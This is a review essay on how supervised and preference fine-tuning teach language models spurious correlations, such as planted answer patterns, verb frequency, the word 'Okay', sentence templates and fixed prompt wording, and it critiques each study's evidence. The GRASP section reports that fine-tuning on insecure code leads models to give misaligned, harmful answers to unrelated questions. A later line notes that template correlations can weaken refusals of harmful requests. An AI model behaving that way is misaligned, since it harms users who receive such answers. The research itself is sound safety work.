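In *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025) compared SFT, DPO and Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO) as ways of fine-tuning on data with planted patterns. They applied each method to instruction-tuned Llama models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters. KTO learns from single answers marked good or bad, so it doesn't need pairs of answers.

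The researchers planted nine patterns in three kinds of task: school mathematics, questions about a document, and instructions with constraints such as a maximum sentence length. Some patterns were surface features. In one set, for example, the right answers to questions about a document contained a date and the wrong ones did not. Other patterns narrowed the range of right answers. To keep the answers to mathematics problems between 1 and 5, they added a last step to the question, such as dividing the result by 20.

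Each pattern appeared in either 10% or 90% of the training examples. The table shows the three models' average accuracy on a wider range of questions, first for the 10% version and then for the 90% version.

| Planted pattern | SFT | DPO | KTO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics: right solutions contain "the", "number" or "in" | 55.1 → 56.7 | 77.5 → 78.1 | 80.2 → 80.7 |
| Mathematics: right answers lie between 1 and 5 | 53.8 → 64.3 | 78.7 → 77.9 | 80.0 → 75.1 |
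| Documents: right answers contain a keyword | 46.6 → 46.9 | 30.5 → 30.7 | 31.1 → 30.6 |
| Documents: right answers contain a date | 39.9 → 42.3 | 31.1 → 30.2 | 30.4 → 31.7 |
| Documents: right answers come from the last 70% of the text | 43.9 → 32.0 | 30.5 → 30.1 | 30.2 → 29.0 |
| Documents: the preferred answer is always "no answer" | 46.5 → 10.8 | 30.9 → 28.4 | 30.7 → 20.0 |
| Instructions: a vocabulary of three words | 38.5 → 32.9 | 40.1 → 37.1 | 38.4 → 39.9 |

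On two further sets of instructions, average accuracy stayed below 14% for every method, which is too low to compare them.

Shuieh and colleagues conclude that DPO and KTO are more robust in mathematics and that SFT is stronger on questions about documents. DPO and KTO scored higher than SFT in mathematics throughout. SFT scored highest on every document set with the 10% version and on three of the four with the 90% version, but it also lost the most accuracy. Its accuracy fell by 36 points when 90% of the preferred answers were "no answer", as would be expected of a model that imitates its training answers.

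The planted words and dates had almost no effect, changing accuracy by between −0.9 and +2.4 points in the nine comparisons that involve them. The large losses all came from patterns that restricted which answers were right or where to find them. In mathematics, SFT was more accurate with the 90% version of both patterns, so its low scores there must have a cause other than the tendency to follow shortcuts that Shuieh and colleagues suggest.

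These results are weaker evidence of robustness than they seem. "The" and "in" are so common that most correct solutions would contain them anyway. The researchers also measured only accuracy, so a model could have started adding pointless dates to its answers without changing its score.

The correlation in the 10% version may not be weak either. If the other 90% of the examples contain no exceptions, the feature still predicts the right answer whenever it separates the two answers in a pair. Zhang and colleagues gave a reward model a strong preference for lists with such pairs making up less than 1% of its training data. Both versions might therefore teach the model the same habit, and comparing them would show no effect. Training on a third set without the pattern would have shown whether they did.

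SFT also involved more training than the other two methods, with three passes over the data instead of one and a learning rate four to seven times as high. DPO's accuracy on the four document sets with the 10% version was between 30.5% and 31.1%, even though the four patterns were quite different. DPO may have looked robust because it had hardly changed the models. Shuieh and colleagues don't report scores from before fine-tuning, which would show whether this is true. They also trained only one model for each combination of size, method, pattern and share, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

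### Word frequency in inference data

Researchers can study a correlation that nobody planted in a similar way once they have found it. In *LLMs are Frequency Pattern Learners in Natural Language Inference*, Cheng, Wang and Steedman (2025) found one in data sets for natural language inference, a task in which a model reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the hypothesis follows from the premise.

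The researchers looked up how common the verbs in each statement are in general English. In all four data sets, the hypothesis's verbs were more common than the premise's when the hypothesis followed from the premise, and less common when it did not. Where the hypothesis followed, its verbs were almost six times as common as the premise's in the EG data set, but only 2% to 5% more common in RTE and MNLI.

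Cheng and colleagues fine-tuned four models on EG and tested them on a separate data set, Levy/Holt. They split the test cases by whether verb frequency predicts the right answer or the wrong one. The scores are areas under a curve (AUC), not accuracies. AUC summarises performance over all possible thresholds for answering yes, and higher is better.

| Model | Frequency helps, before | Frequency helps, after | Frequency misleads, before | Frequency misleads, after |
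|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 74.0 | 85.2 | 61.7 | 62.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama 8B | 73.5 | 80.8 | 65.0 | 62.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 65.3 | 83.6 | 57.2 | 58.8 |
| Llama 3 70B | 84.3 | 85.3 | 70.6 | 69.7 |

The gap between scores on cases where frequency helps and cases where it misleads widened in all four models, from 8 points to 25 in Mistral but by only 2 points in the largest model. On average, scores rose by 9.4 points where frequency helps and fell by 0.3 points where it misleads. These figures mainly show that the models failed to improve where frequency misleads, though Cheng and colleagues write that fine-tuning weakens the ability to reason against the frequency pattern. An average over the whole test would have hidden this, because the improvement on one half would have looked like better reasoning in general.

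They did not retrain a model on data with the frequencies balanced, as the third test would require. A comparison between data sets gives a hint of what might happen. They fine-tuned the DeepSeek model separately on RTE, MNLI and EG, then looked at the valid inferences that each version had missed. On the researchers' frequency scale, the hypothesis verbs led the premise verbs in these cases as follows:

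| Training data | Lead in the training data | Lead in the inferences the model missed |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 44.3 |
| RTE | 1.4 | 29.2 |
| MNLI | 3.4 | 4.6 |
| EG | 173.1 | −10.1 |

The larger the lead in the training data, the larger the share of the model's misses that came from cases where frequency was of little help or was misleading, as one would expect if the model had learned to rely on frequency. But the three data sets also differ in other ways, and the result comes from only one model.

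Verb frequency is also a partly valid clue to whether one sentence implies another. "She whispered to him" implies "she talked to him", but not the reverse, and general verbs such as "talk" tend to be more common than specific ones such as "whisper". In WordNet, a database of word meanings, Cheng and colleagues found that the more general verb in a pair was about three times as common on average. Using frequency therefore helps a model that has no better information. The model overfits when it still relies on frequency even though the verbs' meanings settle the question.

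### Replacing "okay" with "chicken"

Changing one word throughout a training set can show whether a model depends on the word's meaning or only on the text it appears with in training. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (Wang, Dravid and colleagues, 2026) did this during mid-training, a stage between the main part of pretraining and fine-tuning. The experiment therefore shows how a model learns to link a word with the text around it, but it does not test instruction tuning or preference tuning.

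Olmo 3 7B, an open base model, solved 42% of the problems in MATH-500, a standard mathematics test, and 78% when researchers began its answer with a blank line and "Okay". A version trained by reinforcement learning scored 75% without being given this opening. In the mid-training data, "Okay" opened 83% of the synthetic reasoning texts, in which a model works through a problem at length.

To test whether this link caused the effect, the researchers repeated a shortened mid-training run with three versions of the data. The first was the original. In the second, they replaced every "okay" with "chicken". In the third, they made the same replacement and also changed the label "Question:" to "Okay," in a collection of short questions and answers. The table shows percentage accuracy on MATH-500 with different openings.

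| Opening supplied | Original data | "Okay" renamed | "Okay" renamed and reused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.8 | 23.3 | 26.7 |
| "Okay" | 31.9 | 38.3 | 0.2 |
| "Chicken" | 2.4 | 37.2 | 40.1 |
| "Hmm" | 30.4 | 37.5 | 40.2 |

After the change, "Chicken" worked about as well as "Okay" had. With the original data, "Chicken" had led the model to invent a problem about chicken nuggets, but with the edited data the model wrote "Chicken, so I need to factor the expression" and solved the given problem. In other contexts, it still used "chicken" for the bird and the food. Wang and colleagues got similar results when they replaced "alright" with "duck" in a separate experiment, and when they repeated both replacements with another open model, SmolLM3 3B.

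This passes the third test with a very small change to the data. But "okay" still worked after the researchers removed it from the data. The word had already helped before mid-training began, and the model kept that link after the word was gone from the data. "Okay" failed only when the researchers gave it a new use, which led the model to write an unrelated question and answer. Filtering out examples of a learned habit can therefore leave the habit in place, and a developer who wants to remove it may need examples that contradict it.

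Even giving a word a new use may remove the old habit only in some contexts. SmolLM3 had learned "Okay" from reasoning texts that began with a special marker. After the researchers reused the word for questions, accuracy with "Okay" fell to 2.4% when the word followed a blank line but stayed at 25.0% when it followed the marker.

"Hmm" opened only 13 of 148,607 reasoning texts, yet it helped as much as "Okay", so frequency alone does not explain its effect. The model must have generalised from some words to others with a similar use. Accuracy also rose after the edits when no opening was supplied, and Wang and colleagues do not establish why.

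Wang and colleagues' work on reinforcement learning is closer to the subject of fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning raised the probability that Olmo would open with "Okay" from 14% to 65%. The base model solved 77.7% of the problems when it continued openings written by the reinforcement-learned model, while the reinforcement-learned model solved only 43.7% when it continued the base model's openings. Most of the improvement therefore came from the first few words. By the first three tests, "Okay" resembles "delve" or "goblin", words that became more frequent in training and that researchers can trace to the data. It differs on the fourth because it made the answers better. Wang and colleagues found no opening that helped Llama 3.1 8B, so the effect depends on the model.

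### Removing a correlation without naming it

The remedies so far require someone to notice the unwanted feature first. Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, propose a method called GRASP that doesn't. It relies on LoRA, which learns a matrix of changes for each adapted layer. Any such matrix is a sum of simple parts, each of which responds to one direction in the layer's input, v, by pushing its output in one direction, u. GRASP works in three steps:

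1. Fine-tune the model in the ordinary way.
2. Find the largest part of the change in each layer, u vᵀ.
3. Start again from the original model and, at every training step, remove that part from the gradient g, the direction in which training would move the weights:

new g = g − ⟨g, u vᵀ⟩ × u vᵀ

The term ⟨g, u vᵀ⟩ measures how much of u vᵀ the gradient contains. The model keeps what it had already learned along this direction, but fine-tuning can't add to it.

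The method assumes that the largest part is the spurious one. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues argue for this using a data set of insecure code. Fine-tuning on this data makes models give harmful answers to unrelated questions. The examples contain many different security flaws, so what the model learns about flaws is spread over many directions. But they all share the manner of a malicious programmer, which pushes the weights in the same direction every time. The original model also assigns this manner a low probability in code, and low-probability text produces large gradients. The researchers prove that under these assumptions the method finds the spurious direction, with an error that shrinks as the task becomes more varied.

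They tested GRASP on three data sets:

- **Insecure code.** After ordinary fine-tuning, 59.1% of a model's answers to general questions were misaligned, or 4.0% when the researchers excluded incoherent answers. With GRASP, both figures were zero. The model still wrote insecure code, the task it was meant to learn, 92.3% of the time, compared with 93.9% after ordinary fine-tuning.
- **Bad medical advice.** Misaligned answers to general questions, with incoherent ones excluded, fell from 2.7% to 0.5%.
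- **Financial advice from Reddit.** The training texts were 70% right-leaning and 30% neutral. Ordinary fine-tuning raised the probability of a right-leaning answer on other political topics from 33.6% to 47.3%, while GRASP limited the rise to 39.7%.

In the Reddit experiment, GPT-4o also rated the substance of the models' financial advice from 0 to 5. The original model scored 1.69, the model fine-tuned with GRASP 0.99, and the model with ordinary fine-tuning 0.77. Fine-tuning on these texts therefore made the advice worse with either method, though Gilligan-Lee and colleagues describe GRASP's advantage over ordinary fine-tuning as an improvement in the task.

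None of these experiments involved length, lists or favourite words, and it is doubtful whether GRASP would work as well for them. A chat model already uses lists, so training it on more of them might produce gradients too small to stand out. In a data set such as LIMA, whose answers share a uniform style, the largest common change could well be the answer format that the developers wanted to teach, and GRASP would remove it. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues suggest inspecting the directions GRASP finds and judging whether to remove them, so a person still has to decide which correlations are spurious.

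## Sentence structure taken as a sign of the subject

According to *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2025), a model that answers "France" to "Where is Paris located?" may give the same answer to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", which is meaningless. Both questions have the same syntactic template: adverb, verb, proper noun, past participle. If many training questions about countries followed this template, a model could learn to treat the template itself as a sign that the answer is a country.

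The researchers call this a syntactic-domain correlation, where a domain is a subject area or a type of task. A template is a misleading clue to a domain if

P(template | domain) is much larger than P(template)

that is, if the template is much more common in that domain than in the training data as a whole. The clue does harm when someone uses the same template to ask about something else, such as the food in Paris, and the model still answers "France".

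### One template for each kind of fact

To create such a correlation, Shaib and colleagues took facts from TRex, a data set based on Wikipedia. Each fact connects a subject to an object through a relation, such as country, occupation or genre. They treated each relation as a domain and gave it a unique template. For the country relation, a training sentence reads "[subject] is generally understood to have a fundamental association with [object]", and the model has to supply the object. The full set has 21,606 examples across 17 relations.

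The wording is deliberately vague. Every sentence states only that two things are related, because a phrase such as "is located in" would have revealed that a sentence was about a place.

The researchers fine-tuned base and Instruct versions of OLMo 2, a family of open models, with 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters. They then tested five versions of each sentence:

- **Exact:** the wording used in training.
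- **Synonyms:** "is broadly accepted to have a significant connection to".
- **Antonyms:** "is specifically perceived to lack a superficial detachment with".
- **Disfluent:** random words with the same parts of speech, such as "operates bleakly frozen to squeeze every purple happiness under".
- **Paraphrase:** the same meaning in a different structure, such as "a fundamental association exists between [subject] and".

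For the cross-domain tests, they put a fact into a sentence for another relation, such as a country fact into a sentence for genre. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, first with sentences for the fact's own relation and then with sentences for another.

| Version | Base 1B | Base 7B | Base 13B | Instruct 1B | Instruct 7B | Instruct 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 91 → 35 | 92 → 47 | 94 → 37 | 93 → 42 | 92 → 51 | 94 → 40 |
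| Synonyms | 92 → 35 | 92 → 44 | 92 → 42 | 91 → 40 | 91 → 43 | 93 → 42 |
| Antonyms | 91 → 38 | 91 → 45 | 92 → 43 | 90 → 41 | 90 → 49 | 93 → 56 |
| Disfluent | 14 → 18 | 28 → 28 | 7 → 9 | 24 → 25 | 22 → 27 | 13 → 24 |
| Paraphrase | 47 → 42 | 60 → 55 | 81 → 55 | 53 → 44 | 75 → 63 | 84 → 50 |

The paper's abstract says that the correlation can lower performance ("mean 0.51 ± 0.06") but doesn't define the number. The figure matches the average drop in the first row, where accuracy across the six models fell from 93% to 42%, so it is a loss of 51 percentage points, not an accuracy of 51%.

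With exact wording, the Instruct models lost 41 to 54 points and the base models lost 45 to 57, so earlier instruction tuning reduced the loss only slightly. Larger models did no better than smaller ones.

### Template or wording

Replacing words with synonyms hardly affected accuracy, but switching to another relation's sentence cut it by about half. So the models had learned something more general than the exact training sentences, though it is less clear that they had learned the part-of-speech template.

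The disfluent sentences keep the template, yet accuracy on them was only 7% to 28%, so answering "France" to a nonsense question is the exception. These figures don't support Zewe's claim, in the MIT News article *Researchers discover a shortcoming that makes LLMs less reliable*, that the models often gave the correct answer even to complete nonsense.

The paraphrases provide the opposite test because they drop the template. In the two largest models, accuracy fell by 26 and 34 points when a paraphrase came from another relation's sentence. This should not happen if the models had linked each relation only to its template, so they had probably learned some of the typical wording as well. The paraphrase for country, for example, still contains "a fundamental association". The synonym and antonym versions of that sentence also keep "is", "to" and "a" from the original, while the disfluent version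 keeps only "to".

Shaib and colleagues also argue that syntax can override meaning, because the largest Instruct model did as well with antonyms as with synonyms. Their country example doesn't show this, because it replaces both "have" with "lack" and "association" with "detachment". The two changes cancel out, since things that lack a detachment are still connected. In another of their examples, the antonyms do reverse the meaning ("rarely connects to"), so this objection doesn't apply to every relation.

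Models can also make the opposite mistake. *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (2025) tested models on sentences with clauses nested inside other clauses, some of which went against familiar associations by, for example, describing a doctor who delivers mail. It reports that models relied more on meaning and less on structure as the sentences became more complex, with performance gaps of more than 25 percentage points. The two results are compatible because a model can use a familiar structure as a clue to the topic and still fail to use grammar to work out who did what.

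### Which fact the sentence asks for

The vague training sentences make the cross-domain errors hard to interpret. Catalonia can be associated with its country, its capital or its type of region, so when a sentence has only the word "association", the template is often the only clue to which one is being asked for.

In one test, the fine-tuned 7B Instruct model had to complete "There is a fundamental association linking Catalonia with its corresponding". The expected answer was "Spain", but the model wrote "province". Its training had taught it to associate this sentence with the relation "instance of", which connects a thing to its type, so it answered with a type, and "province" is a reasonable one for Catalonia.

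The experiment shows that fine-tuning can teach a model to use the form of a sentence as a sign of its subject. It doesn't show that this clue outweighs clear wording, because the wording was never clear. A sentence that said "is located in" but used the template for genre would be a better test. A control model trained on the same facts, with the templates spread evenly over the relations, would also have helped.

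### Whether the model simply remembers Paris

A simpler explanation for the opening example is that the model outputs "France" whenever it sees "Paris" because the two words appear together so often. Shaib and colleagues reply that a model that had only memorised such pairs would do well on every version of a sentence, whichever relation it came from. The fine-tuned models instead lost about half their accuracy when the sentence came from another relation.

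That reply works for the fluent sentences but not for the nonsense ones. On nonsense sentences, all six models were as accurate or slightly more accurate when the template belonged to another relation, so the correct template gave them no advantage. A model that answers "France" to a nonsense question about Paris has more likely recalled the pair or guessed than recognised the template.

### Looking for the effect in released models

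Outside researchers usually don't know exactly which subjects and templates a released model saw together in training. Shaib and colleagues therefore propose a procedure that only requires some knowledge of the training data:

1. Collect the prompt templates from a data set that the model is known or assumed to have been trained on.
2. Combine every input with every template and record which answers are correct.
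3. For each input, count the templates that led to a correct answer as in-domain and the others as cross-domain. Leave out inputs that the model got right with every template.
4. Rewrite the prompts with synonyms, antonyms, random words and paraphrases, and compare accuracy between the two groups.

They infer what the model has learned from the pattern of accuracy across versions and domains. If accuracy is high both in-domain and cross-domain for every version, the model has memorised the inputs. If in-domain accuracy is high for synonyms but low for antonyms and nonsense, the model has linked the domain to certain words. If the model has linked the domain to syntax, accuracy should be high in-domain, even for antonyms and nonsense, and much lower cross-domain.

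They applied the procedure to parts of FlanV2, an instruction-tuning collection that puts existing data sets into fixed prompt templates. The task in Sentiment140 is to identify the sentiment of tweets, and the task in E-SNLI is to decide whether one sentence follows from another. The table again shows in-domain accuracy first and cross-domain accuracy second, in per cent.

| Data set | Model | Synonyms | Antonyms | Disfluent | Paraphrase |
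|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment140 | OLMo 2 7B | 85 → 48 | 46 → 33 | 15 → 14 | 59 → 24 |
| | Llama 4 Maverick | 33 → 33 | 67 → 22 | 83 → 56 | 50 → 67 |
| | GPT-4o mini | 100 → 44 | 50 → 44 | 25 → 44 | 88 → 67 |
| | GPT-4o | 69 → 36 | 50 → 14 | 50 → 50 | 75 → 57 |
| E-SNLI | OLMo 2 7B | 61 → 46 | 35 → 29 | 33 → 31 | 48 → 43 |
| | Llama 4 Maverick | 84 → 81 | 53 → 53 | 60 → 56 | 72 → 73 |
| | GPT-4o mini | 53 → 22 | 58 → 41 | 63 → 50 | 16 → 6 |
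| | GPT-4o | 44 → 21 | 89 → 72 | 89 → 74 | 33 → 21 |

On two other data sets, one for summarising news and one for common-sense reasoning, OLMo 2 7B and the two GPT-4o models were 16 to 43 points less accurate with synonyms cross-domain than in-domain. Shaib and colleagues conclude that even large, fully trained models rely on the correlation. They except Llama 4 on E-SNLI, where the nearly equal scores suggest memorisation.

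The third step makes this conclusion doubtful, because it sorts prompts by whether the model answered correctly and then compares its accuracy on slightly altered versions of the same prompts. Suppose a model has learned no link between templates and domains. Half of the combinations of input and template are easy for it, with a 90% chance of a correct answer, and half are hard, with a 30% chance. Synonyms don't change these chances. Of the combinations that it gets right, 75% are easy, and of those it gets wrong, only 12.5% are. Its accuracy with synonyms is then

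in-domain: 0.75 × 90% + 0.25 × 30% = 75%

cross-domain: 0.125 × 90% + 0.875 × 30% = 37.5%

The procedure would show a drop of 37.5 points for this model, even though the model has no syntactic-domain correlation. That is about the same as the 37-point drop for OLMo 2 7B on Sentiment140.

Such differences between combinations are common. In *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, a master's thesis on four models from two families, Sadrieh (2026) found that a single template is rarely the best or worst for every example. The interaction between the phrasing and the example accounted for 54% of the variability on average. An input can therefore fail with one template and succeed with another for reasons unrelated to the subject.

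The profiles do not fit the conclusion well either. OLMo 2 7B is the only one of these models known to have been trained on both data sets. On Sentiment140, its in-domain accuracy was 85% with synonyms, 46% with antonyms and 15% with nonsense, which looks more like a link to words than to syntax. GPT-4o fits neither profile on E-SNLI, where it did twice as well with antonyms and nonsense as with synonyms.

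Some of the samples also appear to have been very small. For Llama 4 on Sentiment140, all the in-domain figures are multiples of one sixth and all the cross-domain figures are multiples of one ninth, as if they came from six and nine prompts. With so few prompts, one different answer would change a figure by 11 to 17 percentage points.

Shaib and colleagues call their results for GPT-4o and Llama 4 speculative because they can't confirm that these models were trained on FlanV2. They did not test any reasoning models.

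### More varied sentences as a remedy

The paper recommends more syntactic variety in the training data, especially within each domain, so that no single template identifies a subject. Variety within a domain may not be enough if each relation still has its own templates. If the 17 relations in the synthetic data were equally common and each had one template of its own, that template would be 17 times as frequent in its relation as in the data overall. If each relation had ten templates of its own, each template would be rarer, but still 17 times as frequent in its relation as overall. The ratio falls to 1 only when every relation uses the same templates at the same rates.

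*CausalFlip* (2026) presents a benchmark of questions about cause and effect. It found that models may exploit patterns in how a question is phrased, so as a precaution it uses two forms of question and balances the forms across the categories.

Shaib and colleagues did not test their remedy, but Zewe reports that they want to study it in future work, along with reasoning models. They found that the correlation can weaken a model's refusal of harmful requests. Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) found in *Mood Matters* that more varied sentence forms in the tuning data made refusals less dependent on a request's phrasing.

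For ordinary tasks, the evidence on varied training prompts is mixed. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) found that they helped models follow unfamiliar versions of instructions. Sadrieh found that training on several templates per data set raised average accuracy but did not reliably make a model's answers to the same example more consistent across phrasings.

One reason may be that training on different phrasings changes the model's weights in different directions. For 57% of the trained weights, at least two phrasings gave opposite changes, and averaging them cancelled about a fifth of the total update. Sadrieh's method resolves these conflicts before each update. When training could change all of a model's weights, the method cut the variation for each example by nearly half, with little loss of accuracy. These experiments varied the wording of prompts within each task and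 did not measure whether a model still took a sentence's structure as a sign of its subject.

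## Supervised fine-tuning on one fixed prompt wording

A developer who fine-tunes a model for one task may use the same prompt template for every training example. The rules in the prompt then never change, so the model can fit the training data perfectly without using them. Since early 2025, researchers have disagreed about whether models ignore such rules after supervised fine-tuning because of the training method or because the data is too uniform.

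Both sides compare SFT with reinforcement learning in which a program checks whether an answer is correct. In RLHF, a learned reward model scores the answer instead.

### A card game and a walk through New York

Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, used two tasks whose rules they could change. One was a card game in which the model gets four playing cards and has to write a formula that uses each value once and equals 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test, where the prompt stated the new rule.

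In the navigation task, the model follows written directions through city streets and chooses an action at each point. The training prompts used compass directions such as "north", while the test prompts used terms such as "left" and "slightly right". Both tasks had a text version and a version with images.

The researchers first trained Llama 3.2 Vision 11B on the task with SFT. They then trained the resulting model further with either more SFT or reinforcement learning (RL), using the same amount of computation for each. During RL, a program scored each answer and reported mistakes so the model could try again. The table shows the percentage of card problems solved and of navigation steps chosen correctly under the new rule.

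| Task | Starting point | After more SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, text | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
| Cards, images | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
| Navigation, text | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
| Navigation, images | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |

RL improved every score, while SFT lowered every one. But RL's gains with cards were small and depended on repeated attempts. In a separate comparison, RL raised the score under the new rule by 6.0 points when the model had ten attempts per problem, but by only 0.5 points when it had one.

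Lambert describes the fall from 80.8% to 1.3% as the destruction of spatial reasoning that the model already had. The model may instead have merely kept using its compass words. It could then still have done the "forward" and "stop" steps, which are the same under both rules, but it may never have reached them. In training, a run ended after two failed attempts at a step, and the published example routes begin with a turn. If the test worked the same way, a model that answered "north" instead of "left" would have failed at the first turn.

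The starting model had already been through SFT, and it still chose 80.8% of steps correctly under a rule it had not trained on. The later drop in accuracy under that rule therefore came from continuing SFT for much longer.

### What the supervised stage contributed

When Chu and colleagues applied RL directly to the base model in the text version of the card game, every run failed. The model wrote long, rambling answers from which the program could not extract a formula, so it got no useful reward. RL worked only after a short stage of SFT taught the model the answer format. Chu and colleagues note that the need for SFT depends on the base model, since DeepSeek had trained another model by RL without any SFT.

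The researchers also started one RL run from a version of the model that had received too much SFT and chose fewer than 1% of navigation steps correctly under the new rule. RL did not restore its accuracy, and the model kept following the training rule.

They also tested whether more varied data would help. For the card game, they replaced the perfect training answers with records that included mistakes and the program's corrections. Accuracy under the new rule still fell, and they concluded that the problem was SFT itself, not its data. The experiment doesn't support that conclusion, because it varied the attempts and apparently left the rule unchanged. If every record still counted a king as 10, nothing in training required the model to use the stated rule.

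### Failing at the task or ignoring the instruction

*Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* examined this possibility with two text models, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. It used the card game and Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets in a grid. The Sokoban training prompts called the four moves up, down, left and right, while the test prompts gave them new names, such as the numbers 1 to 4. After SFT, Qwen solved 98% of puzzles and Llama 92% with the training names, but neither model solved any with the new names.

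A score of zero can mean that a model no longer knows how to play or that it ignores the new names. To separate the two, the researchers measured validity. An answer in Sokoban is valid if it uses one of the permitted names. In the card game, it is valid if it gives the face cards their new values and forms a legal formula. For a single answer,

P(correct) = P(valid) × P(correct | valid)

Validity was high early in training and then dropped quickly, except for Qwen in the card game, where it stayed moderate. So the models had mostly stopped following the new instruction.

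The second factor cannot be measured when no answer is valid, so the researchers built "fake" environments, in which the prompt gives the new names but the program still accepts only the old ones. A model that had forgotten how to play would fail in these too. Qwen solved 93% of the fake Sokoban puzzles and Llama 90%. In the fake card game, Llama solved 68% of the problems, close to its 71% under the real training rule. The models could still do the tasks, but they answered as if the prompt had not changed.

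In the card game, by contrast, Qwen solved only 1% of the fake problems but 23% of the real ones when the face cards counted as 5, so it was at least partly following the new rule.

The researchers call their explanation the frozen-prompt hypothesis. In this account, SFT teaches the model to connect the parts of the prompt that vary, such as the position of the boxes, with the right answer. The model can ignore the fixed parts without raising its training loss, just as it can rely on a planted correlation that has no exceptions.

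### Varied prompts and worked reasoning

If the hypothesis is right, varying the rule in the training prompts should help. For Sokoban, the researchers gave the four moves new names in every example. They chose the names at random from a list and explained them in the prompt. For the card game, they used several rules, such as counting all face cards as 8, or counting them as 7, 8 and 9.

They also tried training on worked reasoning instead of bare answers. To produce this reasoning, they trained another model, Qwen3 8B, on each task by RL, had it write 16 solutions to each problem, and kept the correct ones. The table gives the percentage of problems solved, with Qwen2.5 first and Llama second.

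| Training | Sokoban, training names | Sokoban, moves named 1–4 | Cards, training rule | Cards, all faces 5 | Cards, faces 11, 12, 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on answers | 98 / 92 | 0 / 0 | 61 / 71 | 23 / 0 | 6 / 0 |
| SFT on answers, varied prompts | 91 / 91 | 89 / 91 | 78 / 82 | 71 / 64 | 7 / 6 |
| SFT on reasoning | 100 / 99 | 80 / 43 | 95 / 96 | 90 / 91 | 86 / 86 |
| SFT on reasoning, varied prompts | 100 / 99 | 98 / 95 | 96 / 97 | 93 / 93 | 89 / 89 |
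| RL after brief SFT on reasoning | 90 / 43 | 69 / 28 | 93 / 92 | 80 / 87 | 80 / 76 |

In Sokoban, varying the prompts nearly eliminated the failure, while the training method and the kind of answers stayed the same. Performance in the fake environment fell to zero, which confirms that the models now followed the prompt. This result clearly passes the third test (whether editing the data changes the behaviour).

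Varied prompts made almost no difference on the card test that Chu and colleagues used (last column). The varied rules never gave a face card a value above 10, so the models still had no practice with larger numbers. In another test with card values from 14 to 19, the models trained on varied prompts solved only 3% to 4% of the problems. Much of the failure on the original card test was therefore probably due to poor arithmetic, which new wording could not fix. Worked reasoning did fix it, perhaps because the model could try out combinations before it answered.

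Training on reasoning without varied prompts was less reliable in Sokoban. When the moves were named with arbitrary symbols, Qwen solved 22% of puzzles and Llama 21%, compared with 100% and 99% after training on both reasoning and varied prompts. Training on both also helped with harder puzzles that had a larger grid and two boxes, where Qwen went from 19% to 40% and Llama from 8% to 30%.

The researchers conclude that SFT with suitable data can match or surpass RL. Their Sokoban results support this only weakly, because the RL run with Llama solved only 43% of puzzles even with the names used in training. They also reported the saved version of each model with the highest average score across the test conditions, so all the scores may be somewhat too high.

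### Why RL is less likely to erase the rule

RL with a fixed rule does not reward reading the rule either. A policy that always counts a king as 10 gets the same reward in training as one that checks the prompt first. RL must therefore preserve instruction following in some other way.

Lambert's explanation begins with the two directions of the KL divergence, which is

KL(P ‖ Q) = average of log P(x) − log Q(x), for x drawn from P

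SFT minimises KL(data ‖ model), so it lowers the probability of any answer that differs from the example, even a correct one. If the cards are 4, 6, 1 and 1 and the example answer is 4 × 6 × 1 × 1, SFT changes a model that usually answers 4 × 6 + 1 − 1, even though that answer already gets the full reward in RL.

RL with a KL penalty, as in RLHF, minimises KL(model ‖ best policy), where the answers come from the model itself, so the model can improve through small changes to what it already does. This argument does not fully apply to the experiments here, because *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* set the KL penalty to zero in its RL runs, although the model still learned from its own answers.

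Lambert reports that Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal tested which of these differences matters. They found that a model's loss of earlier skills closely tracked its KL divergence from the starting model (R² = 0.96). RL's advantage came from training on the model's own answers, and learning from wrong answers as well as right ones had no noticeable effect.

Their experiments concerned earlier tasks, but *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* tested something similar with changed instructions. It added a penalty to SFT for moving the weights θ away from their starting values:

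loss = SFT loss + α × ‖θ − θ_start‖²

With α at 0.5, Llama's success rate in Sokoban with numbered moves rose from 0% to 62%, while its success rate with the original names fell from 92% to 77%. Staying close to the starting model therefore preserved much of its ability to follow instructions, but varied prompts produced a larger gain with a smaller drop.

### The coverage theorem

Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, tested whether models trained on mathematics generalise to other subjects, rather than to a reworded rule. They argue that SFT generalises to solution methods that are common enough in its training data, and they prove this for a very simple model.

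Each question in the theorem has K possible methods, and each method has a cue in the prompt. In training, a prompt contains a mixture of cues. In the test, it contains the cue for only one method, and the model has to give the matching answer. If p is the share of the training answers to that question that use the method, then for large K:

- SFT's error is at most on the order of 1/K³ if p is at least 1/log K.
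- SFT gives the right answer with a probability of at most 1/2 if p is 1/K or less.
- RL's error is at most on the order of 1/K³ for every method.

With 100 methods, the two thresholds would be about 22% and 1%, and the theorem doesn't cover methods in between. The shares for one question can't add up to more than 100%, so at most four of the 100 methods could be "common enough" to reach the upper threshold.

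The result rests on strong assumptions. The model has a single attention layer and learns in one step. Pretraining has already taught it which answer belongs to each cue, so it only has to learn which parts of the prompt to attend to. The SFT data contain one common method per question and many rare ones. RL maximises the exact average reward over all answers, so the model never has to find a rare method by trial and error.

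Under these assumptions, RL learns all the methods about equally well, but real RL does not seem to do this. Hou and colleagues labelled the methods in answers from an RL-trained model and found that a few were common and many were rare. The theorem shows how uneven data can limit SFT, but gives little reason to expect RL to avoid the same problem.

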